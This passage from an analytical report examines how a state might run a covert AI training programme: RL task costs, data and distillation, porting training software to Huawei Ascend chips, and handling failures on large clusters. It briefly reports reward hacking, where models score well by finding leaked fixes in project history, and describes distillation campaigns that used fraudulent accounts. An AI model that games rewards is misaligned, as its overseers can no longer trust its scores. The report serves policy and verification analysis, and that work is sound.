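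A state could afford the training tasks, and a small programme would have the computing power to use only a limited number. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At 1,000 tokens a second, that takes about nine hours on one H100, so a thousand H100s could run about 80,000 tasks in a month, not counting the computation needed to update the model. At the usual prices, those tasks would cost between $16 million and $160 million. If each took a person ten hours to make (an invented figure), making them all would take 400 people a year, more than the whole team of 300 considered earlier. The programme would probably train on good tasks more than once, so it would need fewer of them, and AI tools can draft many of those.

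The hard part is making tasks that teach the right thing. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work. For instance, a model asked to repair a software project may find the finished repair in the project's history. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks of this sort. CMLKevin and Sun hope to audit such environments for Chinese laboratories, so they have some interest in stressing the problem. Even widely used public tests can be faulty. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4% of a sample of 138 problems had serious faults.

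Tasks must also be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one of them might discard a task when the rate reaches about 70%. Unlike books, a stock of environments therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, even if the outside world hasn't changed. A state could store tasks that are too hard for today's models, but it would have trouble checking that they were possible.

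### Who supplies the experts

Task makers need knowledge of a subject and long experience with strong models more than they need training in AI research. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and making sure they did not ask a chatbot for the answers. Hiring task makers would considerably increase the number of people who know that a covert programme exists, unless the task makers believed they were working for someone else.

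China has a domestic training data industry, but its products are uneven. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the data was carefully made, and the rest was padding. Laboratories have responded by testing whether each supplier's data improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data does not. A covert programme would need to run similar tests, which require chips.

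Chinese laboratories also buy training data abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, on many services of which environments are only a part. Z Finance puts China's budget for high-end data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $280 million, so the two estimates must cover different things.

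That supply could be cut off for political reasons. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, relays a New York Post report that four large American suppliers still worked with Chinese laboratories. One drew only about 2% of its quarterly revenue from China, so it would lose little by stopping. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the United States could end these sales under existing law.

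Expert labour may also matter less than these markets suggest. DeepSeek reports that V4 needed only a small, varied set of human judgements for tasks without a clear right answer, because the model itself learned to grade attempts against written criteria. The scarce input is then good criteria, which a few capable people can write. But a model that grades its own work can miss its own mistakes, so somebody still has to check the grades.

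### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation replaces some of this labour with the output of a stronger model, which can write tasks, grade attempts and supply answers to imitate. DeepSeek used a more elaborate version for V4, training its own teacher models, each a specialist in a field such as mathematics or coding. A single student model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each token.

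That version needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can read from an open-weight model but usually can't get in full from a commercial service. A covert programme could therefore run open-weight teachers on its own chips, where no outside provider would notice, but the teachers would be weaker. Distillation also stops helping once the student catches up with the teacher, so a state cannot surpass the best available models by distillation alone.

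Anthropic has reported the best-documented case of distillation without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What they targeted, according to Anthropic |
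|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |

Anthropic adds that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to American lawmakers, and that in April the State Department warned foreign governments about all three companies.

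China's commerce ministry countered in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That claim and Anthropic's account could both be true. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where ordinary industry practice begins, since every large laboratory distils its own models.

Much less is known about how much the three companies gained than about how many questions they asked. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it published no measurement of this, and it has commercial reasons to think so and has long supported export controls. The volumes are consistent with either a large or a small gain. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, all 16 million exchanges came to 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what V4-Pro was pre-trained on.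 That is a lot of material for post-training, at least for MiniMax and Moonshot. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens, which makes it hard to believe that Claude's answers explain most of V4's ability, though a small number of well-chosen tasks and grades can be valuable.

The newsletter reports that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found V4 about eight months behind the frontier. That result doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a follower could be eight months behind with or without it. A convincing experiment would post-train the same model twice, once with the foreign answers and once without, but only the accused laboratories could run it with the actual data. For now, an analyst can treat distillation as a way to save time and labour, though nobody outside those laboratories has measured how much it saves.

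### Records of real users

Companies learn from their customers what people want models to do and where the models fail. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Huxiu reports that a single record of a user's behaviour in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420), and a full record of someone completing a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. The founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice about technology and was told to give up the product and sell the data.

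A covert programme has no customers, but training may require interaction with them. If it does, the developer has to release its newest model to customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the common objections to the idea that a company could develop very powerful AI in secret, and treats it as serious but not fatal.

The state's permitted AI services could fill much of the gap. In the kind of agreement that Scher examines, companies may go on serving existing models, and a government could demand their logs. These would record what people ask for and which answers they reject, but not how people respond to the secret model, whose mistakes will differ from those of older models. Reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts, so the programme's staff would have to act as its test users.

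That may be enough if the state mainly wants a model for AI research or cyberattacks, since its own engineers would use it. It would be a poor substitute if the state wanted a general assistant for millions of office workers. A state without a large AI service of its own has no logs to collect and would have to buy or steal them.

### What keeps, and what leaves traces

| Kind of data | Can a state store it beforehand? | How it ages | What inspectors could look for |
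|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, code and books | Almost all of it | Slowly; it lacks new events and new software | Large-scale copying of websites after the agreement |
| Licensed and expert-written material | Yes, if the state pays in time | Slowly for facts, faster for exercises | Contracts, payments, the experts themselves |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Yes, but only for skills it foresees | Quickly, as the model masters them | Suppliers' records, unexplained orders, contractors |
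| Outputs of other models | Yes, including whole open-weight models | When stronger models appear | Accounts and patterns of requests at the provider |
| Records of users | Yes, from its own services | As products and habits change | Transfers of logs, staff who handle them |

Most of the traces in the last column come from updating the recipe and data, so a programme that follows a known recipe with stored data would leave few of them.

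Anthropic's account shows that renewing training data can expose a developer. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. Providers of frontier models could therefore help monitor an agreement, if they kept records and shared them. But Anthropic reports only the campaigns it found, so the number it missed is unknown. A large collection of answers shows that someone wants training data, but it doesn't prove that a secret cluster exists, because an ordinary company might want the same data.

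### Reviewing data under an agreement

Scher proposes that developers log their training data and that inspectors review it, arguing that better data can make a model more dangerous even when computation and methods stay the same. An agreement might limit the share of AI-generated text, specify which models may produce it, or exclude certain subjects. Inspectors would first have to verify that the developer used the data they were shown. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but Scher considers them unready for practical use. Inspectors could then use software to detect AI-written text.

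Such rules would be difficult to write and to check. Scher concedes that an improvement in data may be hard to define. Ordinary web pages now include much machine-generated text, so a positive result from detection software would not prove that a developer had broken a limit. Matching phrases against a list of forbidden documents would also be unreliable, because the technique doesn't detect rephrased text, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* notes.

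The larger difficulty is that inspectors can review only the training they know about. A data review might stop a state from using its declared clusters to train on material prepared in secret, but it would not affect a run on hidden chips. Scher also proposes that companies secure their best data, including high-quality environments, in the same way as their secret methods. This would slow even a covert programme using hidden chips, if it had not yet obtained the data, although Scher does not expect the measure to provide continuing assurance. It would also have to begin before the agreement takes effect, while the companies that make the environments are still free to sell them.

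## Moving the training software to domestic chips

Most published training software runs on Nvidia chips. If a state's hidden chips come from another maker, its engineers have to rewrite or replace part of that software before they can train anything. This work, called porting, delays a covert programme at the start and may slow it somewhat for as long as it lasts.

Hidden chips may well be domestic, at least in China. Nvidia and its suppliers keep sales records that inspectors could compare with the chips a state declares, whereas a state controls the records of its own factories. Export controls also limit the supply of foreign chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory,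 the fast memory packaged with the processor, as the bottleneck in domestic supply. Huawei's Ascend family is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, and most of the public evidence concerns it.

### What the software contains

Engineers usually describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source programming framework that runs on many kinds of chip. PyTorch relies on several layers of more specialised software, which differ from one chipmaker to another.

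| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Carry out basic operations, such as multiplying matrices | CUDA code | AscendC code |
| Compiler | Turns shorter, more general programs into kernels | Triton, TileLang | Triton-Ascend, TileLang |
| Communication library | Moves numbers between chips | NCCL, DeepEP | HCCL, DeepEP-Ascend |
| Parallel training framework | Divides the model and the data among chips | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed-LLM |
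| Number formats | Set how many bits each number takes | BF16, FP8, and FP4 on newer chips | BF16 on the 910C, smaller formats from the 950 onwards |
| Checkpointing and monitoring | Save the model regularly and record faults | Part of the framework, or built in-house | The same |

Moving a model to a different chip can also mean changing its number format. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Smaller formats save memory and time but round more coarsely. If a chip has no circuits for a format, engineers have to convert the model to a larger format. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, stores much of its network in FP4, but researchers who trained it on Ascend 910C chips used a BF16 version.

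### How much of the chips' speed a run uses

The standard measure of training efficiency is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It divides the useful arithmetic a training run does each second by the most that its chips could do in theory:

MFU = (6 × N × T) ÷ (n × P)

N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens the whole cluster processes each second, n the number of chips and P the peak speed of one chip. Suppose a thousand H100s train a model with 50 billion active parameters and process 1.33 million tokens a second. They do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second out of a possible 10^18, so the MFU is 40%. MFU is measured only while the run is working. It also depends on the number format, because a chip's peak speed is higher for smaller formats.

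The best recent figure for Ascend comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team, which press reports called Huawei-led, post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The MFU was 11.67% with the settings available in open-source software. It rose to 34.22%, 2.93 times as high, after the team reorganised the work and rewrote many kernels.

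The table converts these figures into time, assuming that a 910C has 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100.

| Chips and software | MFU | Time for 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary good software | 40% | 29 days |
| Ascend 910C, tuned | 34.22% | 42 days |
| Ascend 910C, open-source settings | 11.67% | 124 days |

An analyst who knows only that a state has a thousand 910Cs could therefore misjudge what the chips can do by a factor of three. Once the software is good, the chip's lower peak performance accounts for more of the remaining gap than the software does.

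### The steps of a port

Engineers first have to check that the new version of the software gives correct results, by running the same inputs through it and the original and comparing the outputs. A missing operation stops the program, and a badly broken one produces gibberish, so both are easy to notice. Faults that appear only under certain conditions are harder to catch. In September 2025, Anthropic described a compiler bug on Google's chips that, with some batch sizes and settings, sometimes made the models serving its customers drop the most likely next word. In a training run, a similar fault might show up only as a slightly higher loss than expected, which the team could easily blame on its data.

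The next job is to make the numbers match closely. Two correct programs can give slightly different results because they round at different points or add numbers in a different order. These differences matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small part of the network called a router chooses which experts (sub-networks) handle each token. A tiny change can make the router choose a different expert, which changes the later calculations.

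*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a sequel from the same institute, describes a training run that failed because engineers missed a mismatch between two programs. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to generate a model's attempts and another to update the model. The team ran both on 64 Ascend 910C chips, with V4-Flash as the model, and the programs assigned different probabilities to some tokens. Training appeared normal for more than a hundred updates. Then the updates suddenly became much larger, and the model's scores collapsed at around step 130.

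To find the cause, the team fed identical text to both programs, compared them layer by layer, then searched inside the layers that diverged most. It found two small faults. The programs applied a limit on certain values inconsistently, and they loaded one of the router's settings at different precisions. After the team fixed both, scores rose steadily for all 150 updates. Both programs ran on the same chips, so the mismatch didn't come from a difference between Ascend and Nvidia hardware, and similar mismatches happen on Nvidia chips too. But a team using newer software has more of them to find. *DeepSeek-V4* reports building deterministic, batch-invariant kernels, which give identical results every time, whatever else is in the batch. These make real faults much easier to tell apart from harmless variation.

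Engineers can then tune the kernels. A slow kernel still gives correct answers, so they detect the problem from a low MFU and locate it with a profiler, a program that records how long each operation takes. *SLAI T-Rex* recorded 206,503 kernel launches in one training step of V4-Pro. The kernel for one part of V4's unusual attention mechanism took about 17% of the computing time, more than any other. The chips' vector units were doing arithmetic for less than a tenth of that kernel's running time, because it spent most of the time moving data.

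Many other kernels were tiny operations that wrote a result to memory only for the next one to read it back. Combining such operations into one kernel made one step of the network 8.86 times as fast.

Tuning also depends on details of the particular chip. When Shan and Patel tested memory delays on an Ascend 950PR, the delay was 182 nanoseconds with the work divided into 56 pieces and 391 nanoseconds with 64. This would be expected if the chip has 56 cores of the relevant type and the last eight pieces have to wait for a second round. Shan and Patel also report that Huawei sells many variants of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the chips it produces meet the full specification. A hidden stock of several variants would be harder to tune software for, and in a shared run the faster chips would often wait for the slower ones.

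Chips that train a model together have to exchange data. In the profile of V4-Pro, communication accounted for 52.2% of the time that chips spent running kernels. This was partly because a 910C processor has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the standard settings split each attention layer among four processors, which had to exchange partial results constantly. The team split each layer between two processors instead. It also moved the optimiser's records into the host computers' memory, and fetched each portion while the chips were still working on the previous one.

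Some well-known methods turned out to be unsuitable, so copying a good Nvidia recipe exactly may give poor results on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had published a way of overlapping the communication between experts with computation, but the Shenzhen team rejected a later variant of it. The variant would have needed memory for about twice as many parameters, to speed up something that took only 14.5% of the communication time.

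Last, the software has to keep working through a long training run. If the loss jumps suddenly, invalid numbers appear, or chips stop responding, the team has to return to a saved checkpoint. Hardware failures are one reason experience with large runs is valuable. *SLAI T-Rex* provides little evidence about long runs. Its stability test ran V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 chips without a skipped step or an invalid number, but covered at most 0.84 billion tokens.

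### What post-training leaves unproven

DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on about 39,000 times as many tokens as that stability test covered. The difference in computation is larger, because the test involved V4-Flash, which uses only about 13 billion parameters per token. The test took at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, while pre-training V4-Pro took roughly 10^25.

The 34.22% MFU is more relevant to pre-training than the stability result is. The team updated all of V4-Pro's parameters, so each token needed much the same arithmetic as it would in pre-training. But the cluster had about 1,000 chips, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The MFU would probably be lower on a cluster of ten thousand chips, where communication usually takes a larger share of the time.

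Stability is much harder to extrapolate. Post-training starts from a finished model and changes it only slightly. Pre-training starts from random numbers, makes much larger changes and goes on for months, so a small numerical error has more time to disrupt the run. The collapse at step 130 shows that even a short run can fail in this way. The Shenzhen papers are good evidence that a state could adapt an open-weight model on Ascend chips, but they provide little evidence about whether it could train a new one.

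### The record of training on Ascend

Huawei's own Pangu models are the main evidence that pre-training on Ascend is possible. In 2025 Huawei reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. This took about 10^25 FLOP, as much as V4-Pro, and Huawei reported an MFU above 50%. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, it reported an MFU of 30% on about 6,000 chips.

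Pangu Ultra's MFU is higher partly because it uses all its parameters for every token, which suits the hardware. But if mixture-of-experts cuts computation by a factor of 7 to 11, as Sanderson and colleagues estimated, it makes better use of the chips, because that saving far outweighs a drop in MFU from 50% to 30%. Huawei was also reporting on its own product, and its researchers could ask the chip's designers for help.

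In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities, but had failed to complete a successful run. Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help. Its sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). The report relied on anonymous sources, but it suggests that even a company with excellent engineers could not easily repeat Huawei's success with Pangu.

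Accounts conflict on how far DeepSeek relied on Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4. *The Co-Design*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, quotes Huawei engineers as saying that the training side "could not have happened without the Ascend 950 supernode". Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* mentions a Reuters report of some Ascend use. But when V4 came out in April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a Chinese financial site's copy of a wire story, says that DeepSeek had previously used Ascend mainly for inference.

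The dates support the second view. DeepSeek had already finished pre-training V4 in April, when Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips were still due "by the end of the year". It could have had early samples or used older Ascend chips for part of the work, but it's unlikely to have had enough 950s for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Most plausibly, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 mostly or entirely on Nvidia chips and designed parts of it to run well on Huawei's.

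DeepSeek has since published a lot of Ascend software. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six tools, including TileLang (the compiler in the table above), DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between experts and FlashMLA for attention. At the beginning of December it added DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to customers. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) relays DeepSeek's figures for Ascend 950DT chips. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the first word typically arrived after 277 milliseconds and the rest followed at 138 tokens a second. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报, 2026) quotes an analyst, Zhong Xinlong, who notes that DeepSeek has still not released some of the software for caching and for balancing the load between copies of the model.

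The next test would be DeepSeek's V5 model, which the company reportedly plans to train on Huawei Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily learned of the plan from several people in the industry, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) says that DeepSeek would use the Ascend 950 and train the model in 2027. The reports appear to come from one story, and DeepSeek had a similar intention in 2025.

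Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines this claim alongside DeepSeek's. If Meituan's claim is accurate, pre-training on domestic chips has already happened at a very large scale outside Huawei.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software in 2028 or even 2027, and call the Ascend ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but struggling with training. The two assessments are compatible if "mature" refers to inference. Public evidence of the ecosystem's maturity is now strong for inference but much weaker for pre-training.

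### Ports to AMD, Google and Amazon chips

A new kind of network can break the software on any chip, not just Chinese ones. When DeepSeek released V4, one of Nvidia's own inference programs did not work well with it, and staff at SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the code. AMD's software also had problems. Huawei, which had worked with DeepSeek before the release, reported working support on the first day. Early cooperation with the model's designers may therefore matter more than the brand of chip.

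AMD's chips are the closest comparison, because AMD also has to compete with software built for Nvidia's chips. In late 2024 SemiAnalysis spent five months testing AMD's MI300X for training. It concluded that although the chip's theoretical peak performance was high, bugs made it unusable without help from AMD's engineers.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a more recent port, in which engineers got the model running on four old AMD MI250 accelerators that have no circuits for the FP4 numbers the model uses. They had to get correct output before they could work on speed, and eventually reached about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous users. They did not train the model on these chips or test the quality of its answers at its full context length.

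Frontier training does not require Nvidia hardware. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. But Google has been developing TPUs and their software for more than a decade, and Anthropic's engineers wrote low-level kernels for Trainium in cooperation with Amazon. A covert programme using a domestic chip would probably need similar help from the chip's maker, so more people would have to know about the programme.

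### AI agents as kernel writers

Kernel writing is another job that a computer can score automatically, so it suits AI agents. The Shenzhen team built an agent called AuraKernel, which changes a kernel, tests it on a real chip, studies the profile and tries again. In one campaign it sped up 14 kernels by an average factor of 2.06, with a largest speedup of 11.9 times.

It did less well on the hardest kernels, making the most time-consuming part of V4's attention at most 1.24 times as fast. That kernel took about 17% of the computing time, so the change saved roughly 3% of computing time and less than 2% of the whole step, which includes communication. Large speed-ups of single kernels can therefore have little effect on the MFU.

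The sequel tested several general-purpose agents on 17 kernels from real training and inference work. The table shows the two best.

| Agent | Average speed-up | Kernels more than twice as fast | Tokens per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 1.93 times | 7 of 17 | 82 million |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.69 times | 3 of 17 | 140 million |

About 70% of the tested combinations of model and agent software averaged less than 1.2. The kernels already worked at the start, so the test measures tuning, not the ability to write a missing kernel from scratch. The two best agents used commercial models that a covert programme could not run on its own chips unless it stole them. Newer models were already available by the end of 2026, so the scores may soon look low.

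The agent needed little compute. The 17 kernels took about 82 million tokens each, or 1.4 billion in total. The agent read most of these tokens, but even if it had written them all, an H100 producing 1,000 tokens a second would have needed only 16 days. Each kernel took 6 to 15 hours, and a programme could work on many at once. The team also published its method for finding numerical mismatches as instructions for coding agents. Agents should therefore shorten the first three steps of a port considerably. There is less evidence that they can help with the last two, where each test occupies a large part of the cluster.

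### How long a port takes

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and the Shenzhen government announced the post-training of V4-Pro on Ascend chips six weeks later. The paper reporting 34.22% followed in July. So a capable team went from a new, complicated model to a well-tuned port in about three months. *SLAI T-Rex* lists 65 people, including 24 core contributors, though many worked on data and evaluation. The team also started from Huawei's existing framework, which had taken years to develop.

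DeepSeek's timetable is far longer. It failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and reportedly plans to train one on them in 2027. Those two years are an upper limit on how long the software work takes, because DeepSeek was also waiting for a better chip and had Nvidia chips to use in the meantime.

The estimates below are rough judgements based on these cases. They assume 20 to 40 good systems engineers, AI agents to help them, and a model design that others have already run on the chip.

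| Stage | State with frontier laboratories | State without them |
|---|---|---|
| The model trains correctly | 1 to 2 months | 3 to 6 months |
| MFU of about 30% | 3 to 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Reliable pre-training for months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years |

A team of 40 might be enough to follow a published recipe on Nvidia chips, but it would be too small to do so on domestic chips, because porting the training software could occupy half the team or more. The same work would occupy about a tenth of a team of 300.

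Tuning the software before starting a run saves time overall only if the run is large enough. On a thousand 910Cs, raising the MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% shortens a run of 10^24 FLOP by 82 days, so three months spent on tuning first would gain nothing. The same improvement shortens a run of 10^25 FLOP by more than two years. A programme with modest aims might therefore reasonably start at once with slow software. An inspector who measured its efficiency then would underestimate what it could do later.

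Moving the software mostly causes a one-off delay. After a good port, the lasting loss is about a seventh of the useful work, if 34% is compared with 40%. But each new network design brings back part of the delay, because its unusual operations need new kernels. A programme can largely avoid this by keeping to a design that Ascend already supports, while one that wants to invent better designs will face it repeatedly.

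Public software releases have already removed much of the work for inference. They also help with reinforcement learning, where inference code can generate the model's attempts. But inference code only runs the network forwards. Training software must also run backwards through the network to work out how to change each parameter, and in V4-Pro this backward calculation included the slowest kernel. The Shenzhen team plans to publish its optimised kernels, which would fill part of this gap for the 910C. But nobody has yet released software that an outside team has used to pre-train a frontier-sized model on Ascend chips from start to finish.

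## Judging the value of experience with large training runs

A team with working software still has to keep thousands of chips computing together for weeks or months. Many of the faults it will meet rarely appear on small clusters, so people mostly learn to deal with them on large ones. Part of what they learn is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people pick up on the job and find hard to write down. The analyst has to judge how much time and computing a covert programme would lose without that knowledge.

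### Faults that appear on large clusters

In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure stops the whole run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for nearly six years between failures, but a run on 1,000 chips would fail about every two days, and one on 100,000 chips about every 30 minutes.

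The failure rate varies a lot between clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight chips to a server, a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 50 minutes, but they report a failure every 18 minutes at that size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a much smaller job on 1,024 chips, about six times as often as the Llama 3 rate implies.

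Crashes are easier to notice than slow chips or hung jobs. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and the delay often looks like a network problem. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a hung job may write nothing to its logs until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. ByteDance's system therefore removes a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of waiting to find the faulty one.

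Silent data corruption is even harder to diagnose. A chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the mistake can spread to the whole model because the chips combine their results at every step. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

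Software faults can also stay hidden until a cluster is large. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 chips. A faulty Nvidia library occasionally crashed when a job started, and at full scale a crash was almost certain. For example, if each of 4,096 processes has a 0.1% chance of crashing, the job fails to start 98% of the time, while a test on eight chips fails less than 1% of the time.

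### How often to save the model

After a failure, the team restarts from the last checkpoint it saved. Saving often takes time away from training, and saving rarely means repeating more work. Suppose each save stops training for δ minutes, the team saves every τ minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. Since a failure wipes out half an interval on average, the share of time lost is about

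δ ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2 × M)

This is smallest when τ = √(2 × δ × M), the Young–Daly formula. The Apertus team used it to decide to save every 250 steps. The table assumes the Llama 3 failure rate and one-minute saves.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 78 minutes | 2.6% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

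Experienced developers avoid most of this loss by saving in the background while training continues. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance saves after every step and loses less than 0.9% of its training time to saving.

Restarting also takes time, partly because the chips have to set up their network connections again. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), this can take 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 chips, whereas Meta's rewritten communication library needs about 200 seconds for 98,000. Even so, a full restart at that scale took Meta about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only eight minutes in 18, or 44%, for useful training. Meta then split the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a chip failure stops only that chip's group. This raised the useful share to 80%.

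On smaller clusters, automatic recovery already works very well. ByteDance achieved 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 chips, and Meta achieved 95% to 97% on 32,000. A covert programme with a thousand chips could manage with much cruder methods. If its staff needed two hours to restart the run by hand after each failure, it would lose about 4% of its time at the Llama 3 failure rate and 20% if a failure occurred every 7.9 hours. Inexperience with hardware failures would therefore be a nuisance to a small programme but would cripple one with 100,000 chips.

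### When the loss suddenly jumps

Training can also go wrong when all the hardware is working. A sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike, often passes within a few steps, but sometimes the model doesn't recover and the team has to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

The most detailed public record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi that trained six models. The institute rolled back the largest, with 375 billion parameters, 40 times. Once, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from a checkpoint roughly 50 steps earlier, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. After several more failures, an engineer went back 3,500 steps. That got the run past the trouble spot, but new spikes soon appeared. The size of the gradients, which engineers often watch for signs of trouble, gave no useful warning.

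The team rolled back its 7-billion-parameter model 43 times and its 32-billion-parameter model only 13 times, so size doesn't fully explain the trouble. The team also had experience with large runs. When it trained its previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), most spikes came in the first 40% of training. For K2-Horizon, the team kept the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) at its peak instead of lowering it gradually, and suspects this is why spikes continued to the end.

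DeepSeek's history is similar. The company reported no rollbacks for V3, its late-2024 model. For V4, which had a new design, *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges" and says that rolling back did not stop the spikes from returning. DeepSeek stopped them by capping certain values inside the network and, whenever a spike occurred, no longer updating the router in step with the rest of the network. By contrast, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in its whole run and credits close monitoring. Experience seems to help most when a team repeats a design it knows, and a team that changes the design has to learn some of it again.

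Settings chosen on small models can also mislead. The K2-Horizon team found that one mixture of training data did best in tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but forecast that it would be the worst of three at 32 billion. The forecast gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points on an average of benchmarks, so a newcomer who made this mistake would get a slightly weaker model rather than a failed one.

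### First attempts and later ones

Meta's runs show how much a company can improve. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 servers, and staff kept changing settings mid-run to stop the loss diverging. Two years later, the Llama 3 run used over 16 times as many chips and needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Manual interventions per chip fell more than a hundredfold, although the two counts don't measure quite the same thing and the chips and software had improved too.

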